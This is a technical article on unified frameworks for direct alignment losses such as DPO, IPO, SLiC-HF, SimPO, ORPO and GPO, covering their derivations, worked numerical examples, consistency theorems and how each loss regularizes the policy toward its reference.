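# Unified Loss-Function Frameworks for Direct Alignment Algorithms

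## What a direct alignment loss is made of

Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on preferences, which record which of two responses to a prompt a judge liked better. They use gradient descent to lower an ordinary supervised loss computed on these stored examples. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate reward model to the judge's choices. The language model then writes new responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts it towards the ones with high rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that one supervised loss could replace both steps. Their method, DPO, is the best known of the family, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) catalogues many related methods. Most of the variants change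 only one or two terms of the DPO formula, so this section starts with its derivation.

### From preferences to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). Either a person or another model can choose between the responses. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi et al., 2023), for example, used 64,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

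Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which minimizes $-\log \pi(y|x)$ on good example responses. Here $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability the model gives to the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). One copy of the resulting model, the policy $\pi$, continues training, while a frozen copy serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The SFT loss has no term that penalizes bad responses. When Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on chosen responses only, the log-probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the chosen ones.

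To learn from comparisons, RLHF needs a link between a judge's choices and a numerical reward $r(x,y)$. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a model of paired contests from 1952:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A response whose reward is 1 higher than the other's wins about 73% of the time. This probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same number to both doesn't change it. Fitting a reward model means minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the preference pairs.

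Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the policy itself produces. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as they drift apart. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this drift is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy would learn to produce responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. The procedure takes a lot of memory and compute. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues point out that the reward network and a further "value" network can each be about as large as the policy, and that sampling new text inside the training loop slows every step.

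### The constant that cancels

The KL-regularized objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy, $\pi^*$, is the reference policy reweighted towards high rewards and rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof. Dividing the objective by $\beta$ and rearranging gives $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) + \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

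Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since the sum runs over every possible response. But solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

and the awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to one prompt share it. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference of their rewards, so the term drops out. Putting the trainable policy $\pi$ in the place of $\pi^*$ in the reward model's loss yields the DPO loss:

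$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\rho), \qquad \rho = \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

Each of the two logarithms is a log-ratio. Their difference $\rho$ is the margin, and $v = \beta\rho$ is the scaled margin. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, it is the reward for which the current policy would already be optimal.

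The derivation shows only that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal solutions. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that this holds whenever a best-fitting reward exists, even if the judges' preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. The two methods can still behave differently during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, add that the constraint holds only at the solution and does not actively restrain the policy during training. Much of the variety among later losses comes from attempts to address this gap between training and the optimum.

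### One pair in numbers

In a hypothetical pair, the chosen response has log-probability −40 under the policy and −42 under the reference, and the rejected response has −39 under the policy and −38 under the reference.

| | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −40 | −42 | 2 |
| Rejected response | −39 | −38 | −1 |

The margin is $\rho = 2 - (-1) = 3$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled margin is 0.3 and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-0.3}) \approx 0.554$. The policy has made some progress on this pair, since the loss was $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ at the start of training, when the policy and reference were identical and the margin was zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a scaled margin of 0.3 gives the chosen response a 57% chance of winning.

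The policy still assigns a higher log-probability to the rejected response (−39) than to the chosen one (−40). DPO allows this. The reference model's log-probability was 4 higher for the rejected response, and under the closed-form solution, the optimal policy reverses that order only if the chosen response's reward is higher by more than $4\beta = 0.4$.

### The parts a designer can change

The number attached to each response is its score, which in DPO is the log-ratio. Using the policy's log-probability alone would save the memory taken up by the reference model, but it can rank the same pair in the opposite order, as it does here. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that such disagreement is common. After DPO training, the chosen response had the higher log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. They consider this a defect because text generation uses only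 the policy's probabilities, not the reference model's. On the RLHF view, the disagreement is partly an intended effect of the KL penalty.

The log-ratio comes from using KL as the divergence in the objective. With a different divergence, the same derivation gives a different function of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Length normalization divides a response's log-probability, or its log-ratio, by the number of tokens. Without it, long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities because each token multiplies the response's probability by a factor below one. If the chosen response in the example has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 30, their average log-probabilities per token are −0.8 and −1.3, so the chosen response now scores higher even without a reference model. When Meng and colleagues removed the normalization from their loss, the model's responses became longer and worse.

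A target margin $\gamma$ is a fixed number subtracted from the scaled margin inside the loss, so a small lead for the chosen response is no longer enough. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the DPO loss on the example becomes $-\log\sigma(0.3 - 0.5) \approx 0.798$. The reference policy has a similar effect, except that its offset varies from pair to pair. In the example, the scaled margin of 0.3 is the sum of −0.1 from the policy's own log-probabilities and +0.4 from the reference's. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) tested whether combining the two offsets helps by adding a target margin to DPO while keeping the reference. Performance fell steadily as $\gamma$ grew. The paper suggests that a target margin helps a loss without a reference because it acts as a substitute for one. The parts of a loss therefore interact, and a change that improves one loss can harm another.

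Losses also differ in how they compare the responses. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores, while a pointwise loss pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down separately. If both log-ratios in the example fall by 3, to −1 and −4, the margin is still 3 and the DPO loss is still 0.554, although the policy now makes the chosen response less probable than the reference does. In a pointwise loss, the term for the chosen response would rise. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that earlier work had largely overlooked the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses.

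The loss shape $f$ is the function applied to the scaled margin. DPO's logistic shape keeps falling as the margin grows, though ever more slowly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues warned that if the data always favour one response over another, Bradley–Terry can only fit them with an infinite reward difference, and the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$. This is common, since most datasets hold a single judgment per pair. A squared loss avoids the problem because its minimum is at a finite margin.

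The last component is the weight on each training example. Every loss shape already implies one. In DPO, the gradient of each log-probability is multiplied by $\beta\sigma(-v)$, which is about 0.043 for the example and shrinks as the margin grows. A designer can multiply in another factor that depends on the prompt or the pair. Zhao, Winata and colleagues call this contextual scaling and list two methods, WPO and MallowsPO, that differ from DPO only in this factor.

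### Five losses in these terms

DPO is the baseline. It scores each response with a log-ratio derived from the KL divergence, without length normalization. It then compares the scores in pairs, using a logistic loss with no target margin.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, keeps DPO's score but changes the shape to the squared error between the margin and a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$.

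SLiC-HF, which appeared in the same month as DPO, applies a hinge (a loss that is zero once the margin passes a threshold $\delta$) to plain log-probabilities and uses an SFT term in place of RLHF's KL penalty. Later work often presents it in altered form. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives it DPO's log-ratios and drops the SFT term, with the omission stated. The table in *RainbowPO* keeps the SFT term but lists a reference policy, which the original formula lacks.

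SimPO changes the score to the length-normalized log-probability, drops the reference and adds a target margin.

ORPO also drops the reference model and normalizes by length, but it scores a response by its log-odds. It adds the SFT loss so that a single training stage handles both supervised fine-tuning and preference alignment.

The table applies each preference loss to the example, without the SFT terms. Here $a$ is the average log-probability per token and $o$ is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ with $p = e^{a}$.

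| Method | Loss on one pair | Settings | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.554 |
| IPO | $\left(\rho - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | 4 |
| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\ \delta - \log\pi(y_w) + \log\pi(y_l))$ | $\delta = 1$ | 2 |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(a_w - a_l) - \gamma)$ | $\beta = 2,\ \gamma = 0.5$ | 0.474 |
| ORPO | $-\log\sigma(o_w - o_l)$ | none | 0.378 |

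The values are on different scales, so a lower number does not mean a better method. The meaning of $\beta$ also changes between rows. In SimPO it multiplies a per-token average, and Meng and colleagues recommend values of 2 to 2.5, about twenty times the value used here for DPO.

### Why a unification is wanted

Names and derivations are a poor guide to which losses differ. ORPO is presented in terms of odds, with no reward, yet Zhao, Winata and colleagues showed that its preference term is close to a DPO loss with length normalization, no reference, and a $\beta$ that varies with the probability of the rejected response. On the example, this approximation gives 0.407, while ORPO gives 0.378. Length normalization was later a central idea of SimPO, and according to *RainbowPO* the literature had not noticed the connection. Gorbatovski and colleagues observe that SimPO can itself be treated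 as having a reference, a uniform policy that gives every token the same probability. After division by length, this reference contributes the same constant to both scores, so it cancels.

A common form would also help researchers judge conflicting experimental claims. In 2024 Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a judge model compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Gorbatovski and colleagues later trained a range of methods in the same two stages, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each, and found that none did better than DPO. Meng and colleagues had tuned their baselines too, so careless tuning does not obviously explain the disagreement. But if two losses differ only by a rescaling of $\beta$, any gap between their results comes from the search over settings, and researchers need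 the algebra to identify such cases.

Researchers do not yet agree on how to divide a direct alignment loss into parts. *RainbowPO* has seven components. Gorbatovski and colleagues use two, the score and the type of comparison. Raheja and Pochhi use three, one of which, the source of the data, is not part of the loss. These schemes can be compared by how well they help researchers predict, before training a model, how changing one part will alter the result. Tang and colleagues predicted from the loss shape alone that the squared loss would need a smaller $\beta$ than the logistic loss. It did in their experiments, and the best performance was about the same for both.

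## Convex functions of the margin: one family for DPO, IPO and SLiC

Generalized preference optimization (GPO), the framework of Tang and colleagues, keeps DPO's score and its pairwise comparison and varies only the loss shape. Any suitable loss $f$ from the literature on binary classification can replace DPO's logistic function, so the training objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(y_w,y_l)}\big[f(\beta\rho)\big]$$

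An earlier paper, *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (September 2023), described DPO as logistic regression on preference data and SLiC as almost a support vector machine, a classifier that uses the hinge loss. GPO extends this comparison from two losses to a family and adds a theorem about what the losses in that family optimize.

### Reward learning as classification

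A binary classifier outputs a real number whose sign is its prediction of the label, +1 or −1. The product of the output and the true label is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. The most direct loss counts errors, but gradient descent cannot use this "0–1 loss" because it is flat everywhere except for a jump at zero. In practice, training minimizes some smoother function $f$ of the product.

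For preferences, the input is a pair of responses $(y_1, y_2)$, and the label is +1 if the judge prefers $y_1$. In principle the classifier could be any function of the pair. RLHF needs a reward for each single response, however, so the natural classifier is the difference $r(y_1) - r(y_2)$. Swapping the two responses flips the sign of both the difference and the label. One can therefore always write the chosen response first and drop the label, which leaves

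$$\mathbb{E}_{(y_w,y_l)}\big[f\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)\big]$$

With a logistic $f$, this is the usual loss for a Bradley–Terry reward model, but Tang and colleagues do not assume the Bradley–Terry model. They attribute the use of a reward difference to RLHF's aim of maximizing a reward, which presupposes that a single number can describe each response.

The last step, as in DPO, is to replace the reward difference with $\beta\rho$, which turns a loss for reward models into a loss for policies.

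### Six losses

Tang and colleagues list six classification losses. Three correspond to existing alignment methods, and the other three had no counterpart when the paper came out in early 2024. The table gives each loss as a function of the scaled margin $v = \beta\rho$, with its value at $v = 0.3$ (the example pair from the previous section) and at $v = 3$ (a pair with ten times the margin).

| Loss | $f(v)$ | $v = 0.3$ | $v = 3$ | Slope at 0 | Method |
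|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-v})$ | 0.554 | 0.049 | −0.5 | DPO |
| Squared | $(v-1)^2$ | 0.490 | 4.000 | −2 | IPO |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-v)$ | 0.700 | 0 | −1 | SLiC |
| Exponential | $e^{-v}$ | 0.741 | 0.050 | −1 | none |
| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0,\,1-v)^2$ | 0.490 | 0 | −2 | none |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{v})^2$ | 0.181 | 0.002 | −0.25 | none |

The exponential loss comes from AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. The truncated quadratic is a smooth version of the hinge. It equals the squared loss at $v = 0.3$, but past $v = 1$ it stays at zero while the squared loss rises again. At $v = 3$ the squared loss is four times its value at the start of training, when $v = 0$, while the other five losses are all close to zero. This difference at large $v$ affects how far the policy moves from the reference, as the next section explains.

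The SLiC and IPO rows differ from the original methods. The SLiC row is the altered version described earlier, and the IPO row uses a different $\beta$. The original IPO loss of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues pulls the margin $\rho$ towards $1/(2\beta)$, whereas GPO's version, $(\beta\rho - 1)^2$, has its minimum at $\rho = 1/\beta$. For the same target margin, GPO's $\beta$ is therefore twice IPO's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target margin is 5 in the original loss and 10 in GPO's version, so anyone comparing IPO results across papers has to check which convention each one follows.

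The Savage loss has a further problem: GPO is a family of convex functions, and this one is not convex. Let $s = 1/(1+e^{v})$, which is the probability that the rejected response wins under the Bradley–Terry model. Then $f = s^2$, and since $s' = -s(1-s)$,

$$f'(v) = -2s^2(1-s), \qquad f''(v) = 2s^2(1-s)(2-3s)$$

The second derivative is negative when $s > 2/3$, which means $v < -\ln 2 \approx -0.693$. The loss is therefore concave on pairs where the policy's implicit reward gives the rejected response more than a two-thirds chance of winning. A quicker way to show that the Savage loss is not convex is to note that it always lies between 0 and 1, while a convex function on the whole real line cannot be bounded above unless it is constant.

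This is an error of classification more than a reason to avoid the loss. The flattening on the left limits the influence of badly misjudged pairs, some of which may simply carry wrong labels, and Tang and colleagues mention the loss's robustness to outliers. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, chose non-convex losses deliberately. Their losses satisfy $f(v) + f(-v) = K$ for some constant $K$. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped at random, the expected loss on a pair becomes

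$$(1-\varepsilon)f(v) + \varepsilon f(-v) = (1-2\varepsilon)f(v) + \varepsilon K$$

When $\varepsilon$ is below one half, this has the same minimizer as the loss on clean labels. The Savage loss does not have this exact symmetry. The theory of human choice in *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also permits non-convex losses but requires them to be monotonic, which excludes IPO's squared loss.

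### Why the policy loss and the reward loss share a solution

The main theorem of Tang and colleagues extends DPO's equivalence with RLHF to every $f$. According to the theorem, minimizing $\mathbb{E}[f(\beta\rho)]$ directly gives the same policy as fitting a reward model by minimizing $\mathbb{E}[f(r(y_w) - r(y_l))]$ and then finding the best KL-regularized policy for that reward.

The proof matches policies with rewards. For any policy $\pi$ with implicit reward $r_\pi$, the difference between the implicit rewards of two responses is $\beta\rho$, so the reward loss of $r_\pi$ equals the policy loss of $\pi$. Conversely, any reward $r$ has an optimal policy $\pi_r$, whose implicit reward differs from $r$ only by a constant that cancels in the difference, so the reward loss of $r$ equals the policy loss of $\pi_r$.

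Let $r^*$ minimize the reward loss. If some other policy had a lower policy loss than $\pi_{r^*}$, its implicit reward would have a lower reward loss than $r^*$, which is impossible. This argument does not require $f$ to be convex, so the theorem also covers the Savage loss.

It rests on several assumptions, the first being that training finds the global minimum. A convex $f$ makes the loss convex in $v$, but $v$ depends on the network's weights in a complicated way, and gradient descent on those weights may stop elsewhere. The minimum also has to exist. As noted earlier, the logistic loss has no minimum when one response is always preferred.

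The policy must also be able to represent any distribution over responses for every prompt. A real network has a fixed size and shares its weights across prompts, so it may be unable to represent $\pi_{r^*}$. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Gopalan and others that a restricted set of policies can prevent DPO from representing the true reward even when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

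Even if all of this holds, the solution may not be unique. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, where the reference policy is uniform but the data compare only $y_1$ and $y_2$. The squared loss then fixes the ratio $\pi(y_1)/\pi(y_2)$ but does not constrain $\pi(y_3)$, so a policy that produces $y_3$ 99% of the time can have the same loss as one that produces it 1% of the time. The theorem still holds, since each of these policies is optimal for some loss-minimizing reward, but those rewards assign $y_3$ arbitrary values. They prove that the squared loss has a unique minimum if the data cover exactly the responses to which the reference policy gives positive probability. Preference datasets for language models fall far short of this coverage, since they usually contain only a handful of responses per prompt.

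### The slope at zero

Tang and colleagues require $f'(0) < 0$ as well as convexity, so that the loss falls as the margin starts to grow from zero. This condition excludes convex functions such as $(v+1)^2$, which would train the policy to favour rejected responses, and $v^2$, which would keep it at the reference.

The condition comes from the theory of classification, where it guarantees Bayes consistency. A loss has this property if minimizing its expected value yields predictions with the same sign as those of the best possible classifier. For preferences, the best classifier sides with the majority: if judges prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p$, it outputs the sign of $2p - 1$. The expected loss on this pair is

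$$C(v) = p\,f(v) + (1-p)\,f(-v), \qquad C'(0) = (2p-1)\,f'(0)$$

If $p > 1/2$ and $f'(0) < 0$, then $C$ slopes downwards at zero. Since $C$ is convex whenever $f$ is, its minimum lies to the right of zero, the correct side. If $p < 1/2$, the minimum lies to the left.

Tang and colleagues state the theorem for convex, continuously differentiable functions. The hinge has a corner at $v = 1$, so the theorem as stated does not cover it, but the argument above still applies because it depends only on the slope at zero. The Savage loss is not convex and needs separate treatment. Its expected value is $p\,s^2 + (1-p)(1-s)^2$, which is lowest at $s = 1-p$, so $v$ again has the right sign.

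For the logistic loss, Wills and colleagues add a quantitative version. They measure accuracy as how often the policy, compared with the reference policy, raises the probability of the response a judge prefers relative to the other response. This accuracy falls short of the best possible predictor's by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the amount by which the policy's logistic loss exceeds that predictor's. For example, if the loss is within 0.005 of its minimum, the accuracy is within 10 percentage points of its maximum. Wills and colleagues point out that high accuracy in this sense doesn't guarantee better text, since both responses in a pair can become less probable.

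Nishimori and colleagues connect consistency to the quality of the policy. They show that losses with this kind of guarantee (their related term is "classification-calibrated") produce a reward that ranks responses in the same order as the true reward, so the resulting policy has a higher expected true reward than the reference policy. They assume that a true reward exists and agrees with the majority on every pair, that the data cover every possible pair, and that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. Full coverage is again the least realistic of these assumptions for language.

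GPO's use of the theorem has another gap. Bayes consistency applies to a classifier that can assign any number to any pair, but a reward model assigns each pair the difference between two scores, so its numbers for A over B and B over C determine its number for A over C. Tang and colleagues conjecture that some of the results carry over when the Bradley–Terry model is approximately right, and leave a precise statement to later work.

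### What reward each loss learns

Two losses can agree on which response is better and still disagree about how much better it is. For a single pair, minimizing $C(v)$ gives the reward difference that each loss aims for:

| Loss | Learned difference | $p = 0.75$ | $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, Savage | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 1.10 | 4.60 |
| Exponential | $\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 0.55 | 2.30 |
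| Squared, truncated quadratic | $2p-1$ | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Hinge | $+1$ if $p > \frac{1}{2}$, $-1$ if $p < \frac{1}{2}$ | 1 | 1 |

The hinge loss discards the strength of the preference and keeps only its direction. The logistic loss learns the log-odds, which grow without limit as the judges approach unanimity. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of every pair are exactly the difference between two true rewards, so the logistic loss recovers the true reward up to a constant. The optimal policy then satisfies a formula given in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024):

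$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $p = 0.75$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the last factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. If three-quarters of the judges prefer one response, the policy will therefore almost always produce it rather than the other, unless the reference model strongly favours the other.

For the squared loss, the learned reward has a formula that does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that generated the responses in the dataset, and let $p(y \succ \mu)$ be the probability that $y$ beats a random response from $\mu$. Tang and colleagues give the learned reward as $p(y \succ \mu)$, up to a constant. But with the loss written as $(v-1)^2$, the reward is $2p(y \succ \mu)$, up to a constant, which matches the doubled $\beta$ described above. Doubling both the reward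 and the KL coefficient leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The formula requires both responses in each pair to be independent draws from $\mu$.

A four-response example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues shows how the two rewards differ when the Bradley–Terry model fails. Response $y_4$ beats each of the others 75% of the time. The other three form a cycle: $y_1$ beats $y_2$ 99% of the time, $y_2$ beats $y_3$ 75% of the time, and $y_3$ beats $y_1$ 75% of the time. The table gives the rewards that minimize each loss if all pairs are equally common, shifted so that each column averages zero. A response compared with itself counts as half a win.

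| Response | Average win probability | Reward from squared loss | Reward from logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.498 | −0.005 | −0.02 |
| $y_2$ | 0.378 | −0.245 | −0.54 |
| $y_3$ | 0.438 | −0.125 | −0.27 |
| $y_4$ | 0.688 | 0.375 | 0.83 |

The order is the same in both columns. At the minimum of the logistic loss, each response's predicted average win probability equals its actual one, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted probability. The two losses therefore always rank the responses the same way when pairs are independent draws from one distribution, and differ only in how they space them. Both rank $y_1$ above $y_3$, although $y_3$ usually wins when the two are compared. Because the preferences form a cycle, every ranking gets at least one pair wrong.

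In the paper's experiment, with a KL coefficient of 0.1, IPO favoured $y_4$ while DPO favoured $y_1$. The paper attributes DPO's choice to the 99% win over $y_2$. But if the pairs were sampled evenly, the policy that minimises the DPO loss would make $y_4$ several thousand times as probable as $y_1$. Uneven sampling or incomplete training could explain why DPO favoured $y_1$ instead.

### ΨPO, the earlier framework

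Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had posted a general framework of their own, ΨPO, in October 2023, a few months before GPO. It starts from an objective to maximize:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function on the interval from 0 to 1. It acts on the judges' preference probability, which does not change during training. In GPO, $f$ acts on the scaled margin, which depends on the policy. $\Psi$ rises with the strength of the preference, whereas $f$ has to fall as the margin starts to grow.

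The objective has the same form as RLHF's, with the average of $\Psi(p(y \succ y'))$ over $y'$ as the reward of $y$. Identity preference optimization is named for setting $\Psi$ to the identity function, $\Psi(p) = p$, which makes the reward equal to the average win probability. Setting $\Psi$ to the log-odds gives the same optimal policy as DPO and RLHF if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

Without that condition, the match no longer holds. In the four-response example, averaging the log-odds gives $y_1$ a reward of 0.60, while the logistic loss gives it −0.02. The difference arises because the 99% win has so much weight in the average. $y_4$ still has the highest reward, 0.82. On these data, the concern about extreme preferences therefore applies more strongly to ΨPO with log-odds than to DPO's own loss.

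ΨPO also does not supply a ready training loss for every choice of $\Psi$. A dataset records single judgments, each 0 or 1, whose average is $p$. When $\Psi$ is the identity, a judgment can replace the probability, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use this to derive IPO's squared loss. They count each pair twice, once in each order, with targets of $1/\beta$ and 0 for the margin, and the two squared errors combine into one with a target of $1/(2\beta)$. The same step fails for DPO because its $\Psi$ is the log-odds, which is infinite for a single judgment. By contrast, every $f$ in GPO gives a loss that we can compute directly from a dataset, but the reward behind it has a simple formula only in special cases.

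Raheja and Pochhi's unification of January 2026 confuses ΨPO with GPO. It defines ΨPO as the expected value of a convex function $\Psi$ of the scaled margin and credits the definition to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, but that formula is GPO's. Their references include the GPO paper, and the three functions they list for DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF are the same as GPO's. Under their definition, IPO corresponds to $\Psi(z) = (z-1)^2$, which is not the identity function that IPO is named after. The confusion could also mislead someone designing a new loss, since minimizing an increasing function of the margin, such as the identity, would train the policy to prefer rejected responses.

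Their survey also wrongly lists SimPO, ORPO, KTO and GRPO as special cases of the formula. None of their losses is a function of $\beta\rho$ alone. SimPO and ORPO do not use DPO's margin, as the previous section described. KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and GRPO is an online reinforcement learning method.

### Preferences and losses outside the family

Tang and colleagues acknowledge two limits. The first is that GPO inherits RLHF's assumption of a single reward for each response, so it has difficulty with preferences that are not transitive. They suggest replacing reward maximization with a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the four-response example, always giving $y_4$ meets this definition. Without $y_4$, only a mixture of the three remaining responses would meet it, because each of them loses to one of the others.

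Wills and colleagues have since worked out how much this assumption costs DPO. For any three responses, the score differences around the triangle must sum to zero:

$$[r(y_1) - r(y_2)] + [r(y_2) - r(y_3)] + [r(y_3) - r(y_1)] = 0$$

The judges' log-odds need not sum to zero around a cycle. In the example, they sum to $4.60 + 1.10 + 1.10 \approx 6.79$ (the terms shown are rounded). The paper calls the average square of this sum over random triples the triangle-curl, and it is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. The triangle-curl appears in an upper bound on the gap between the best achievable logistic loss and the ideal, and also in a lower bound if the preferences and scores are bounded. A larger network can reduce the error from approximating the scores, but not the error due to a nonzero triangle-curl.

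Even preferences without cycles can be impossible for a reward to reproduce. Suppose judges prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ and $y_2$ to $y_3$, each 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model requires odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, for $y_1$ over $y_3$. If judges instead prefer $y_1$ to $y_3$ 75% of the time, the preferences are transitive, but no reward can reproduce them. The limit on GPO is therefore somewhat broader than the GPO paper's remark about non-transitive preferences suggests, at least for the logistic loss.

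The second limit is that the equivalence theorem does not apply to losses with an added supervised term, such as those of SLiC-HF and ORPO. Its proof requires every policy to have the same loss as its implicit reward, but the supervised term depends on the policy's probability for a single response, which a difference between two rewards cannot express.

GPO also treats every judgment as binary, although some datasets record whether a response was slightly or significantly better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces binary classification with ordinal regression, which learns from the data how large a reward difference each grade of preference represents.

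## How the loss shape keeps the policy near its reference

RLHF subtracts an explicit KL penalty from the reward, but none of the GPO losses contains such a term. Only the way $f$ responds to the margins in the dataset can keep the policy near its reference. Tang and colleagues approximate each loss for small margins and also examine its slope at large ones. These two analyses rank the six losses differently, and the paper's summarization results match the ranking by slope better.

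### A squared penalty near the start of training

At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero. A second-order Taylor expansion replaces $f$ near zero with a parabola that has the same value, slope and curvature there:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\beta\rho)\big] \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\rho] + \frac{f''(0)\,\beta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$$

Since $f'(0)$ is negative, training lowers the first-order term by raising the average margin. The second-order term grows as margins move away from zero in either direction, so it penalizes departures from the reference. Tang and colleagues call this penalty offline regularization because it is averaged over a stored dataset. For the example pair with $v = 0.3$, the expansion of the logistic loss gives $0.6931 - 0.15 + 0.0113 = 0.5544$, which matches the exact value to four decimal places.

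Completing the square shows that, up to constants, the approximation is the squared loss $(k\beta\rho - 1)^2$, where $k = |f''(0)/f'(0)|$. So near the reference, every smooth loss in the family behaves like IPO with $\beta$ multiplied by $k$, and a larger $k$ means stronger regularization at the same $\beta$.

| Loss | $f'(0)$ | $f''(0)$ | $k$ | Slope at $v = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | −2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
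| Truncated quadratic | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential | −1 | 1 | 1 | −0.135 |
| Logistic | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.119 |
| Savage | −1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | −0.025 |
| Hinge | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this measure, DPO with $\beta = 0.2$ should stay about as close to the reference as the squared loss with $\beta = 0.1$. The hinge loss is linear around zero, so the expansion predicts no regularization. Tang and colleagues note that the method does not suit a loss with a corner.

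The ratio agrees with the learned rewards from the previous section when preferences are nearly even. If 55% of judges prefer one response, the squared and exponential losses are both minimized at a reward difference of 0.10, while the logistic and Savage losses are minimized at 0.20 and so move the policy twice as far. At 99% the agreement no longer holds, and the exponential loss is minimized at more than twice the reward difference of the squared loss.

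Strictly, the expansion is valid while the scaled margin $v$ is small. Tang and colleagues describe it as valid while the policy stays close to the reference, but with $\beta = 10$ a margin of 0.1 already gives $v = 1$. At that point the parabola for the exponential loss has stopped falling, while the loss still has a slope of −0.37. A strongly regularized policy can therefore be close to its reference but outside the range where $k$ is informative.

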